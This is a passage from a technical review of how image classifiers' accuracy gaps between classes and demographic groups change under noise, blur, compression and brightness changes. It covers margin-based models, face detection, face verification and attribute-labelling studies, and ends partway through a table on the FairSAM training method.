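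where $z$ converts a share to the probit scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network answers "frog" for 85% of frogs and 30% of everything else, and "cat" for 50% of cats and 3% of everything else. Then $d'$ is 1.56 for frogs and 1.88 for cats. The network is better at telling cats from other things, although its accuracy on cats is 35 points lower.

More recently, Shah and colleagues examined 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks and confirmed that the cat class is weak under attack. It had the lowest guaranteed resistance in 13 of the networks. Their method covers only small, targeted changes, so it cannot show whether dogs would again be the weakest class under frost.

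With ten classes or a thousand, a single difference $A_a-A_b$ no longer suffices. Shah and colleagues report the range from the best class to the worst, and also the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Applied to the accuracies $A_1,\dots,A_K$ of $K$ classes with mean $\bar A$, it is

$$\mathrm{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}|A_i-A_j|}{2K^2\bar A}.$$

This measure is zero when all classes are equal and, unlike the range, accounts for the classes between the highest and lowest. A simpler alternative is the normalised standard deviation, the standard deviation between classes divided by the average.

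*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses the normalised standard deviation alongside worst-class accuracy, and its results show that the two can conflict. It tests four networks, all trained to resist attacks, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Under Gaussian noise their average accuracy was between 71% and 76%, but their accuracy on the worst class was 20 to 25 points lower. Under a change to the colour channels, two of the networks compared as follows:

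| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Normalised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 69.9% | 53.6% | 0.184 |
| CFA | 64.7% | 47.9% | 0.172 |

CFA is the more equal of the two according to the last column, but it is less accurate both on average and on its worst class. Choosing by equality alone would therefore favor the network with the lower worst-class accuracy.

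Worst-class accuracy can be misleadingly low when there are many classes with few test images each. If a classifier were exactly 90% accurate on every one of 1,000 classes and were tested on 50 images per class, the lowest score would typically be about 74% by chance alone. The 2025 work on soft labels therefore reports accuracy on the worst tenth of classes for its larger datasets.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested CLIP and two similar models, set up to return a list of plausible labels instead of a single answer. On ordinary photographs, the lists included the right label about 90% of the time. On drawings of the same 1,000 classes, the overall figure was still about 86%, but 10% to 12% of the classes fell below 70%. In the paper's simulations, almost no class fell that low by chance. For some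 classes, the lists never included the right label. Larger versions of the models were more accurate overall, but the share of classes below 70% hardly changed.

Sharma and Dutta also looked for ways to predict which classes would fail. For each class, they measured how often CLIP's list of possible labels for a drawing included the right one. This rate had a correlation of only 0.14 with the class's accuracy on clean photographs, but 0.70 with its accuracy on drawings. For these models, accuracy on clean photographs barely predicted which classes would do badly on drawings. This is indirect evidence about noise or blur, because drawings are not corrupted photographs and including the right label in a list is easier than giving it as the single answer.

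## Why a gap can be hidden on clean images and appear on degraded ones

Dai and colleagues found a large accuracy gap between the sexes on corrupted chest X-rays that was almost absent on clean ones. Their ordinary network for detecting fluid around the lungs was right on 80.95% of one sex's clean X-rays and 81.88% of the other's. On corrupted X-rays, the figures were 78.30% and 63.85%. The size of this gap is uncertain because these figures are inconsistent with the overall accuracies printed beside them. Together, they imply that the first group made up 28% of the clean images but 55% of the corrupted ones, although both sets should show the same patients.

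Clean accuracy can conceal such a difference because it counts right answers without showing how close each one was to being wrong.

### Margins

A colour image 224 pixels wide and high is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the border between regions is its decision boundary. An image's margin is its distance from this boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer.

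Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use the term robustness bias for cases where one group's images lie significantly closer to the boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else's. If $d(x)$ is the margin of image $x$, they plot for each group $g$ the curve

$$I_g(\tau)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ d(x_i)>\tau\big].$$

This is the share of the group's images that the classifier labels correctly and that no change of size $\tau$ or less could push across the boundary. At $\tau=0$ it equals the group's clean accuracy.

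In their toy example, a straight line separates two labels without error. The points belong to two groups, drawn as circles and crosses. For one value of $\tau$, 70% of the circles but 30% of the crosses lie within a distance $\tau$ of the line, so $I_g$ falls from 100% to 30% for the circles and to 70% for the crosses. A second line also separates the labels perfectly, but 30% of each group lies within that distance. Both lines would get the same score on an ordinary test, which makes this a simple case of underspecification.

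To summarise the curve in one number, Nanda and colleagues compare areas:

$$R_g=\frac{\mathrm{Area}(I_g)-\mathrm{Area}(\bar I)}{\mathrm{Area}(\bar I)},$$

where $\bar I$ is the average curve of the other groups. (The paper writes a sum here, but elsewhere it describes the same expression as a mean.) The area under $I_g$ works out as the group's average margin, with wrong answers counted as zero. A score of −0.2 therefore means that the group's average margin is 20% shorter than that of the others.

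Two groups can have the same average margin but different curves. Suppose every image in group $a$ has a margin of 1, while half of group $b$'s images have a margin of 0.1 and the other half 1.9. The areas are equal and $R_g$ is zero, yet a change of size 0.5 could alter half the answers for group $b$ and none for group $a$.

Nobody can calculate exact margins for a deep network, because its boundary is too complicated. Nanda and colleagues estimated them using adversarial attacks and randomised smoothing. An adversarial attack finds a change to the image that alters the network's answer, so the true margin can be no larger than that change. Randomised smoothing averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of an image and gives a radius within which the averaged answer almost certainly stays the same. This radius is a lower bound on the margin of the smoothed classifier, not of the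 original network.

In a test on a simple linear model whose margins could be calculated exactly, the attacks correctly showed whether a group was closer to the boundary than the others for 125 of 151 groups from five datasets. Smoothing did so for 101. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the smoothing estimates are less reliable.

Nanda and colleagues trained networks to assign people to age classes using UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Images of Black people tended to lie closer to the decision boundary in every network, and images of Asian people and of children under 15 tended to lie farther away. For people aged 15 to 25 or over 60, the direction varied between networks. They conclude that robustness bias depends partly on the data and partly on the trained model. Some of the bias came from pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed clear differences between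 groups after one pass through the face images, whereas a network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage, when it was still close to guessing.

### From margins to errors under noise

A margin is the distance to the boundary in the most harmful direction, but noise moves an image in a random direction. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, a simple formula links the two. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, so the chance of a wrong answer for an image with margin $d$ is

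$$\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value and $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives an example. If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, the decision boundary is only 0.23 away from the image. The same noise typically moves an image with 3,072 pixel values by about 5.5, more than 20 times as far. The classifier is still correct 99% of the time because nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary.

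A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, but the paper found that the formula's prediction was close for most test images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. A group with shorter margins should therefore lose more accuracy under Gaussian noise. This evidence applies less readily to blur or fog, because they change each image in a direction that depends on its content.

### A gap that grows and then shrinks

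The formula covers one image at a time. A small model extends it to whole groups. Suppose a two-class classifier gives each image a single score, and count the score as positive if it leads to the right answer and negative if it leads to the wrong one. Within a group, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 1, so clean accuracy is $\Phi(m)$. A corruption adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every score. The variances add up to $1+s^2$, and accuracy becomes

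$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right).$$

Let $m$ be 3 for group $a$ and 2 for group $b$.

| Noise $s$ | Accuracy, group $a$ | Accuracy, group $b$ | Group gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 81.4% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 76.7% | 68.6% | 8.0 |
| 8 | 64.5% | 59.8% | 4.7 |
| 16 | 57.4% | 55.0% | 2.5 |

Both groups lose accuracy at every step, but the gap first grows to more than four times its clean size and then shrinks. On clean images, nearly all scores in both groups are well above zero, so the difference in margins affects few answers. Moderate noise changes many of group $b$'s answers, while most of group $a$'s scores are still high enough to stay above zero. Under extreme noise, the sign of the score is almost random, so accuracy in both groups approaches 50%. A test at $s=16$ alone would find a gap barely larger than the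 one on clean images.

To find the peak, write $k=1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and let $a$ and $b$ also stand for the two groups' mean scores. The gap is $\Phi(ak)-\Phi(bk)$. Its derivative with respect to $k$ is $a\varphi(ak)-b\varphi(bk)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Setting this to zero and taking logarithms gives

$$k^2=\frac{2\ln(a/b)}{a^2-b^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{a^2-b^2}{2\ln(a/b)}-1}.$$

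With means of 3 and 2, the gap peaks at $s\approx2.3$, where accuracy is 88.7% for group $a$ and 79.0% for group $b$, a difference of 9.7 points.

When the two means are nearly equal, the gap peaks where both accuracies are about 84%, which is $\Phi(1)$. For a two-class classifier that is almost perfect on clean images, the gap is therefore easiest to see at levels that bring accuracy down to roughly 75% to 90%. These will often be middle or high levels, depending on the corruption. If both groups are already below 84% on clean images, the model predicts that noise will only narrow the gap. In Dai and colleagues' test on faces, an ordinary network started at 74% and 83%, and the gap shrank from 9.0 to 6.0 points under level 5 noise. The model correctly predicts that the gap narrows but overestimates by how much, giving a gap of about 3 points.

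*Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* (Yucer, Poyser and colleagues, 2022) also reports a gap that rises and falls. The study tested face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network was trained on uncompressed images and tested on JPEGs saved at several quality settings, where lower numbers mean stronger compression.

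| JPEG quality | Bald people | People with curly hair | Group gap, in points | Standard deviation over all 21 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 96.6% | 93.2% | 3.4 | 1.31 |
| 15 | 90.4% | 82.4% | 8.1 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 85.9% | 75.8% | 10.1 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 59.5% | 8.1 | 3.85 |

This pair fits the expected shape, but many other pairs do not, and the overall spread between groups was still rising at the strongest compression. The gap is also too large for the model, in which equal noise could open a gap of at most about 5 points from these two clean accuracies, half of what Yucer and colleagues measured. Compression must have harmed recognition of people with curly hair more than their slightly lower starting accuracy can explain.

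### Equal noise during training

Noise can also produce unequal errors by changing what a model learns. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. Each person has a true feature $z$, and the number to predict is $y=\beta z+\alpha$ for everyone. The regression is given only $x=z+u$, where $u$ is random noise with mean zero and the same distribution in both groups. It has unlimited data, so neither group's errors come from having fewer examples.

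Part of the variation in $x$ is noise, so the best-fitting line is flatter than the true one. Its slope is $(1-\Lambda)\beta$, with

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

A flatter line pulls every prediction towards the average of the whole population, which does the most harm to a group whose own average is far from it. Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives the exact difference between the groups. For a single feature, the difference in average error (true value minus prediction) is

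$$\big|\Lambda\beta\,\Delta\mu\big|,$$

and the difference in average squared error is

$$\big|(\Lambda\beta)^2\,\Delta v-(p_1-p_0)(\Lambda\beta\,\Delta\mu)^2\big|.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta v$ are the differences between the groups in the mean and variance of $z$, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the groups' shares of the population.

In the paper's example, $y=z$ and the noise has a variance of 1. The green group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and the orange group has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The paper describes the orange group as twice as large, but its printed results are correct only if the green group is, and it later describes green as the majority. With green twice as large, the variance of $z$ is 8/3, the sum of the average variance within the groups (2/3) and the variance between their means (2). The fitted line has a slope of 8/11 and an intercept of 6/11.

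| | True average | Average prediction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green group | 1 | 14/11 (1.27) | −3/11 (−0.27) |
| Orange group | 4 | 38/11 (3.45) | 6/11 (0.55) |

The average errors differ by 9/11, or 0.82, and the orange group's average squared error is 0.26 higher. If the orange group were twice as large, as in the text, the variance would be 17/6, the slope 17/23 and the difference in average error 18/23, or 0.78, which doesn't change the conclusion.

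Giving the regression each person's group as an extra feature removes the difference in average error. But with these numbers, its predictions for two people from different groups with the same true feature then differ by 1.8 on average.

This mechanism requires noise in the training data, but most corruption tests add noise only after training. Trained on clean data, the regression would have found the true line. Noise at test time would then leave the average error at zero and add 1 to the squared error in both groups, so there would be no gap. The result is more relevant to classifiers trained on noisy images than to those trained on clean ones. Khani and Liang tested this mechanism on tables of data about crime, law students and school pupils. Added noise increased the difference between groups when their averages or sizes differed, and had little effect when the groups were similar.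 It is an open question whether an image network trained on noisy pictures would behave the same way.

### Details that one group's images depend on

In the margin model, equal noise always leaves the group with the higher clean accuracy ahead. Equal noise therefore cannot explain the chest X-ray results, where the group slightly ahead on clean images ended 14 points behind. Reproducing those accuracies in the model requires noise of about 0.5 for one sex and 2.4 for the other, even though the tester applied the same corruption to both. A possible reason is that the corruption removes or obscures details that matter more for classifying one group than the other.

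There is direct evidence that networks rely on different kinds of detail for different object classes. An image can be separated into coarse patterns such as shading (low frequencies) and fine ones such as texture (high frequencies). *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) built artificial datasets in which one class contained information at every frequency. The networks could still recognise that class when the test images contained only some of the frequencies, so they had learned to rely on only part of the available information. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023) measured each class separately and found that different classes depended on different frequency bands. Blur removes high frequencies first, so it should reduce accuracy more for classes that a network recognises by fine texture. By the same reasoning, it should reduce accuracy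 more for patients whose disease shows up in tiny details, such as specks of calcium in a mammogram, although this is an inference from results on object classes, not groups of people.

Yucer and colleagues' figures for skin type show a reversal like the one in the X-rays. On uncompressed photographs, the network was 2.0 points more accurate for people with the darkest of six skin types than for those with the lightest. At JPEG quality 5, it was 10.7 points less accurate. One cause appears to be how JPEG files store colour. By default, they keep brightness at full resolution but store only one colour value for each block of four pixels. When Yucer and colleagues stored colour at full resolution too, the network made fewer false matches (cases where it took two different people for the same person) in every group. The spread of false match rates between groups also fell by 16%, so lost colour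 detail explains part of the difference but leaves most of it unexplained. Yucer and colleagues also suggest that compression destroys fine facial detail, such as the shape of the eyelids, but they did not test this separately.

A loss of detail can be hard to see in the usual measures of image quality. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied nine neural networks that can compress a face into a very small file. Two of the usual measures, PSNR and SSIM, were almost identical for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. But when a separate classifier estimated skin type from the compressed faces, its accuracy fell sharply for African faces and stayed relatively stable for the others.

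Some of this fall came from damage to the pictures themselves. At the strongest compression, human annotators' ability to identify the original skin type of African faces dropped by 32%, because the faces had become lighter. But the classifier's accuracy dropped further than the annotators', so Qiu and colleagues blurred the original photographs without compressing them. Blur alone changed the classifier's prediction for more than 30% of African faces to a skin type rare in that group, compared with at most 6% of faces in any other group.

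The gap under blur could also arise because the network defaults to one skin type. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was any skin type that made up at least 5% of the person's group, and on blurred African faces the classifier usually changed its answer to type 3. If type 3 is common in the other groups, a classifier that tends towards type 3 on every blurred face would lose accuracy only on African faces, even if blur affected all groups' images alike.

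Low contrast is another possible explanation, because a little noise could hide a mole that is only slightly darker than the skin around it. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Paxton, Kapo and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the evidence for this. The researchers trained three networks to outline skin lesions in two public collections of close-up photographs. They measured contrast in each picture by comparing the full range of colours inside the lesion with the range in the surrounding skin. Lower contrast was associated with larger errors in all three networks, while skin tone itself was only weakly associated with most measures of accuracy.

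Most of the patients had light skin, so the weak association is not good evidence that skin tone is unimportant. Paxton and colleagues also added no noise to the pictures, so their results show that low contrast goes with more errors on ordinary photographs, but not that noise makes the difference larger. A tester could test whether it does by splitting each group's pictures by contrast and plotting a severity curve for each part.

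### Unequal sensitivity and unequal exposure

So far, both groups have received the same corruption. A classifier can also serve one group worse in practice just because that group's images are more often poor. Suppose a classifier is equally accurate for two groups at every level of quality, but the groups' images differ as follows:

| | Clean | Mildly degraded | Severely degraded | Accuracy in use |
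|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, either group | 95% | 85% | 60% | |
| Share of group $a$'s images | 80% | 15% | 5% | 91.75% |
| Share of group $b$'s images | 50% | 30% | 20% | 85.0% |

People in group $b$ get wrong answers almost twice as often. A test that corrupts everyone's images equally would find no gap at any level, because the groups are equally sensitive to corruption and differ only in how often their images are corrupted.

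If $\pi_g(s)$ is the share of a group's images at level $s$, its accuracy in use is $\sum_s\pi_g(s)A_g(s)$. The difference between two groups then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_s\bar\pi(s)\big[A_a(s)-A_b(s)\big]+\sum_s\bar A(s)\big[\pi_a(s)-\pi_b(s)\big],$$

where the bars denote the average of the two groups. The first sum is due to unequal sensitivity and the second to unequal exposure. Suppose group $b$'s accuracy were 80% on mildly degraded images and 50% on severely degraded ones. Its accuracy in use would fall to 81.5%, and the difference between the groups would be 10.25 points. Sensitivity would account for about 2.4 of them and exposure for 7.9. In that case, better cameras or clearer instructions for taking photographs would help group $b$ more than a better classifier would.

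A group's exposure to noise can strongly affect the accuracy gap. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify people in face photographs as male or female and compared two age groups. With level 5 noise on everyone's images, accuracy was 56.9% for one group and 62.9% for the other. When only the first group's noise was reduced to level 4, its accuracy rose to 63.1% and the gap almost vanished.

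A network built on DINOv3 gave a very different result in the same unequal test. The first group's accuracy fell by 19.4 points under level 4 noise, while the second group's fell by 8.0 under level 5. The gap grew from 7.4 points on clean images to 18.8 because the first group's greater sensitivity to noise outweighed its lower exposure.

Exposure can differ between groups even when everyone is photographed under the same conditions. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) examined 127,319 pictures from MORPH, a collection of portraits similar to police or passport photographs. On a scale from 0 to 255, facial skin had an average brightness of 139 for African-American men and 188 for Caucasian men. Wu and colleagues labelled the darkest 5% of all pictures strongly under-exposed and the brightest 5% strongly over-exposed. There were 10.9 million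 pairs of strongly under-exposed pictures of different African-American men, and 1,650 such pairs for Caucasian men. For strongly over-exposed pairs, the numbers were about 15,000 and 10.5 million.

Strong under-exposure and strong over-exposure both increased false matches. With ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, the false match rate for African-American men was 24% higher on strongly under-exposed pairs than on pairs of medium brightness. For Caucasian men, it was 166% higher on strongly over-exposed pairs. Brightness explains little of the difference between the two groups. On pairs of medium brightness, ArcFace's false match rate was still almost four times as high for African-American men (0.037% compared with 0.010%). A commercial program had the opposite pattern, with 0.003% for African-American men and 0.010% for Caucasian men.

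Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person. However, their categories mix camera exposure with skin tone, because a correctly exposed photograph of very dark skin can still fall among the darkest 5%. The plain grey background in every MORPH picture can help separate the two. If the background is equally bright behind two people, the camera exposed both pictures similarly, and a difference in the brightness of their faces comes from their skin or from the light that fell on it.

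## Evidence from face images

Researchers have compared groups on corrupted images in three tasks: finding the faces in a photograph, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and giving a face a label such as "male" or "blond". Only labelling is strictly classification, but the largest and most finely graded tests come from work on finding and matching faces.

### Finding faces

The largest test, a 2022 study by Dooley and colleagues, covers commercial face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic ones (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face). The team applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severity levels to 66,662 photographs from four collections, producing about five million corrupted images. To keep large groups from dominating, they used at most 1,500 photographs of any one combination of attributes, such as women aged 19 to 45 with darker skin in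 bright light.

The score measures how well a detector's rectangle on the corrupted photograph overlaps with its own rectangle on the clean one, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. A detector can therefore lose points for a rectangle that is slightly too big, even though it has found the face.

In all 24 combinations of detector and photo collection, corruption affected the results more for the oldest people than for the middle-aged. Corruption affected the results more for masculine-looking people in 19 combinations and for feminine-looking people in four, with no difference in one. The gender result surprised Dooley and colleagues, because earlier audits of face recognition had reported bias against women. They suggest that hair may change how much of the picture a woman's head takes up, but they had no head-size measurements to test this.

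Only Casual Conversations, a collection of video frames of actors, records skin type. All six detectors did worse on people with darker skin, but the odds ratios were only slightly above 1. If a detector scored 70% for lighter skin, an odds ratio of 1.1 would mean a score of 68% for darker skin. The collection supplied 1.6 million corrupted images, so even a difference too small to matter in practice could be statistically significant.

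An earlier paper on the three commercial services gives error rates that are easier to interpret. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) used the same photographs and counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the corrupted copy than in the original. They also drew rectangles by hand on 772 images and found that this count correlated closely with a proper precision score (0.91).

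| Photographs | Groups compared | Error rates on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | Feminine, masculine | 18.8%, 19.8% |
| MIAP | Feminine, masculine | 13.7%, 15.4% |
| Casual Conversations | Feminine, masculine | 8.9%, 9.6% |
| Casual Conversations | Lighter skin, darker skin | 8.5%, 9.7% |
| Casual Conversations | Bright light, dim light | 7.8%, 12.5% |

On UTKFace, the fourth collection, the error rate was about 9.0% for both genders, but some combinations of attributes had larger differences. Among men aged 19 to 45, those with darker skin had 35% more errors than those with lighter skin.

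Lighting affected the error rate more than skin type did, and it complicates the comparison of skin types. In the sample, 36% of the photographs of darker-skinned people were dimly lit, compared with 21% for lighter-skinned people. If only lighting affected the error rate, this imbalance would make the rate about 0.7 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people. The actual difference was 1.2 points, so more than half of it may be due to unequal exposure to dim light, and the rest to unequal sensitivity to corruption. The 36% and 21% figures partly reflect the limit of 1,500 photographs per combination, so they don't show how often either group is photographed in dim light in everyday life.

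The difference between skin types was also smaller in dim light. In the 2021 paper, the odds ratio was 1.09 in bright light and 1.03 in dim light. Dooley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the difference fell to zero in dim light, but in their appendix the remaining difference was statistically significant for three of the six detectors (Google, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) and not for the other three (Amazon, Microsoft and MogFace).

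Both papers pool their results across the five severity levels. Their appendices separate the results by corruption type and by group, but not by level. A pooled difference of 1.2 points could mean 1.2 points at every level, or 6 points at level 5 and none at the other four.

### Matching two photographs

Tests of face verification report results separately for different strengths of distortion. In *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues examined whether a network that treats groups equally on clean images still does so on distorted ones. They tested four existing networks, mainly on the MORPH portraits. For each group, they used 3,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people, and distorted one picture in each pair.

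The networks were set to accept 1% of the pairs that show different people. The reported "accuracy" must be the share of same-person pairs that the network accepts, because it sometimes falls below 4%, which would hardly be possible if it covered both kinds of pair. Its chance level is therefore about 1%. The table shows the effect of blur on ArcFace, one of the four networks. The last column converts the gap between groups to the probit scale, which shows whether the gap has grown more than the groups' different starting points would explain.

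| Blur strength | Men | Women | Gap, in points | Gap, in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 99.67% | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 2.0 | 99.70% | 98.07% | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| 2.4 | 99.30% | 96.93% | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| 3.0 | 97.07% | 92.67% | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| 3.4 | 93.70% | 85.80% | 7.9 | 0.46 |
| 4.0 | 81.07% | 63.53% | 17.5 | 0.53 |

Measured in percentage points, the gap became more than 70 times as large. On the probit scale, it rose at first, then fell back and ended only a little above its starting value. On clean images, where the accuracies look equal, the network wrongly rejected 3 pairs for men and 10 for women, so women may already have been closer to the point at which it rejects a match. If so, blur that affected both groups similarly would produce most of the later gap. LightCNN-29 showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 84.7% for men and from 99.8% to 72.3% for women,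 while the probit gap stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6 at every blur strength.

The gap is still harmful, whatever its size on the probit scale. At the strongest blur, ArcFace rejected 36% of women's genuine matches and 19% of men's, so women would be locked out of their accounts more often. But the probit comparison does weaken the claim that blur made an unbiased network biased. The other two networks, SENet50 and ResNet50, were already 5 to 6 points less accurate for women on clean pictures.

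The brightness results are much stronger evidence that one distortion can affect two groups differently. Majumdar and colleagues multiplied every pixel value by a fixed factor and capped the results at 255, the maximum.

| Brightness factor | ArcFace, lighter skin | ArcFace, darker skin | ResNet50, lighter skin | ResNet50, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 99.97% | 99.93% | 98.80% | 99.17% |
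| 1.5 | 91.93% | 99.40% | 28.03% | 79.30% |
| 2.0 | 43.83% | 85.50% | 2.57% | 3.80% |
| 2.5 | 16.07% | 60.07% | 1.87% | 0.93% |

For ArcFace, the gap remains large on the probit scale, at more than 1.1 units for every factor above 1. The likely cause is the cut-off at 255. Wu and colleagues measured average facial brightness in MORPH, and multiplying their averages by 1.5 gives 282 for Caucasian men and about 209 for African-American men. The lighter face loses much of its detail to the cut-off, while most of the darker face stays below it. A person might well find the lighter face harder to recognise too, so this gap is partly a property of the images.

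A test at a single corruption strength can miss a gap between groups. With ResNet50, the difference was 51 points at a factor of 1.5 but about 1 point at 2.0, where the network accepted hardly any genuine pairs from either group.

Majumdar and colleagues concluded that Gaussian noise affected men and women about equally, but the range they tested offers only limited support for this. Their strongest noise had a standard deviation of 40 on the 255-point scale (0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is between severity levels 2 and 3 in ImageNet-C. LightCNN-29 was still at least 98.5% accurate for both genders at that strength, so there was little room for a gap. For ResNet50, the gap between men and women was 5 points on clean pictures, 10.8 at a standard deviation of 30 and 6.3 at 40, so the effect looks negligible if only the first and last figures are compared.

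Salt-and-pepper noise produced a larger gap between men and women. When it turned 9% of pixels black or white, ResNet50 accepted 55.6% of men's genuine pairs and 35.7% of women's. ArcFace accepted 3.7% for each gender, so its rates were again equal only because it rejected nearly all genuine pairs.

Covering parts of the face gives some evidence about which details the networks need. With the nose covered, three of the four networks were about 9 to 22 points less accurate for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, while ResNet50 was 2 points more accurate for people with darker skin. Accuracy differed little between the two groups when the mouth or forehead was covered. Majumdar and colleagues mapped which regions the networks responded to, and suggest that distortion shifts a network's response towards less useful regions for some groups. The maps show only example faces,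 so they are not strong evidence for this explanation.

### Plotting bias against strength

In *Fair SA*, Joshi, Suau and colleagues (2021) plot the difference between groups directly instead of drawing an accuracy curve for each. They tested four face-recognition networks under nine kinds of image change, including blur, noise, exposure and rotation, on about 20,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA. CelebA has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "young", "pale skin" and "wearing hat". For each attribute, their curve shows the gap between people who have it and everyone else. A positive value means the network performs better on those who have it.

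The area under this curve summarizes the result for one group and one kind of change in a single number, and a grid of these numbers gives an overview of a network. Joshi and colleagues compare networks by adding up the absolute values in the grid. However, because they take absolute values only after computing each area, a group's lead at one strength of change can cancel its deficit at another.

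Of the four models in the verification test, OpenFace had the smallest differences between groups on clean photographs but the largest overall on altered ones. It also performed worst overall on clean photographs.

The ranking also depends on the task. FaceNet had the smallest overall differences in verification but the largest in self-matching, where a network matches an altered picture to its own original. VGGFace2 had the smallest overall differences in self-matching, but at the highest strengths it had the largest for young people under motion blur, for men under saturation and for people with pale skin under exposure. As motion blur increased, FaceNet's bias towards young people grew and then shrank. Joshi and colleagues attribute the decline to its poor performance on heavily blurred pictures, and recommend reading such a curve together with the network's overall performance.

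Some differences are in the direction expected from what each change does to a face. High exposure put people with pale skin at a disadvantage and favoured those with black hair or bushy eyebrows. In self-matching, blur and JPEG compression favoured young people. Joshi and colleagues suggest that blur and compression remove fine details that help identify older faces, but they did not test this separately.

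### Labelling faces

Amazon's service also estimates gender, and Dooley and colleagues' 2021 paper compared its estimates with the self-reported gender of people in the Casual Conversations dataset. The service was wrong on 9.1% of clean images and 21.6% of corrupted ones. Its error in estimating age rose from 5.9 to 8.3 years. These figures combine all groups, so they show that corruption makes the estimates less accurate but do not measure a gap between groups.

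Some of the gender errors may be failures to find the face. Under zoom blur, the gender error was 61%, which is worse than guessing between two answers, and the face-counting error was 43%. Under Gaussian noise, the gender error was 32% and the face-counting error was 29%. If an image with no detected face counted as a gender error, missed faces could account for a large share of both gender error rates.

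Dai and colleagues do report labelling accuracy by group. They used standard training on clean photographs for a ResNet-18, then tested it on corrupted ones. When the model labelled people in CelebA photographs as blond or not, the accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 4.5 to 15.3 points under level 3 Gaussian noise. When it judged whether people had a big nose, the gap between age groups grew from 14.0 to 21.5 points under level 3 snow. The gap between age groups shrank under level 5 noise in the gender-labelling test discussed earlier, but that test used FairFace, which has a similar number of photographs from each group.

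In the hair test, accuracy stayed almost constant for one sex, at 97.7% on clean photographs and 97.6% on noisy ones, but fell from 93.2% to 82.4% for the other. This could be because the network recognises hair colour better in noisy pictures of the first sex, or because it answers "not blond" whenever a picture is too noisy. If very few people of the first sex were blond, answering "not blond" would leave accuracy for that sex almost unchanged. Separate error rates for blond and non-blond people would show which explanation is right.

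Accuracy on FairFace had fallen towards chance for both age groups, so the shrinking gap there doesn't contradict the other two results. The three tests also differ in task, collection, corruption type and level, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of severity.

### Training for equal losses

FairSAM, the training method that Dai and colleagues propose, builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the training loss $L(w)$ small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's scores are. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays small even after a slight change:

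$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the change and $\rho$ limits its size. (A further term in the full formula keeps the weights small.) At each training step, the program first shifts the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$u=w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}.$$

It then computes the adjustment that would reduce the loss at $u$ and applies it to the original weights $w$. Repeating these steps favours networks that are barely affected by small changes to their weights, and such networks often perform better on altered images too.

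A large group can still dominate $L$, so FairSAM gives each group the same total weight in the loss. Within a group, it gives more weight to images on which the shifted network does badly. Dai and colleagues compared FairSAM with several alternatives, including GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. In the table, group $a$ is the group the paper calls advantaged, and a negative gap means the network is less accurate for group $a$.

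| Test | Training | Group $a$, clean → corrupted | Group $b$, clean → corrupted | Gap ($a-b$), in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair by sex, level 3 noise | Ordinary | 97.7% → 97.6% | 93.2% → 82.4% | 4.5 → 15.3 |
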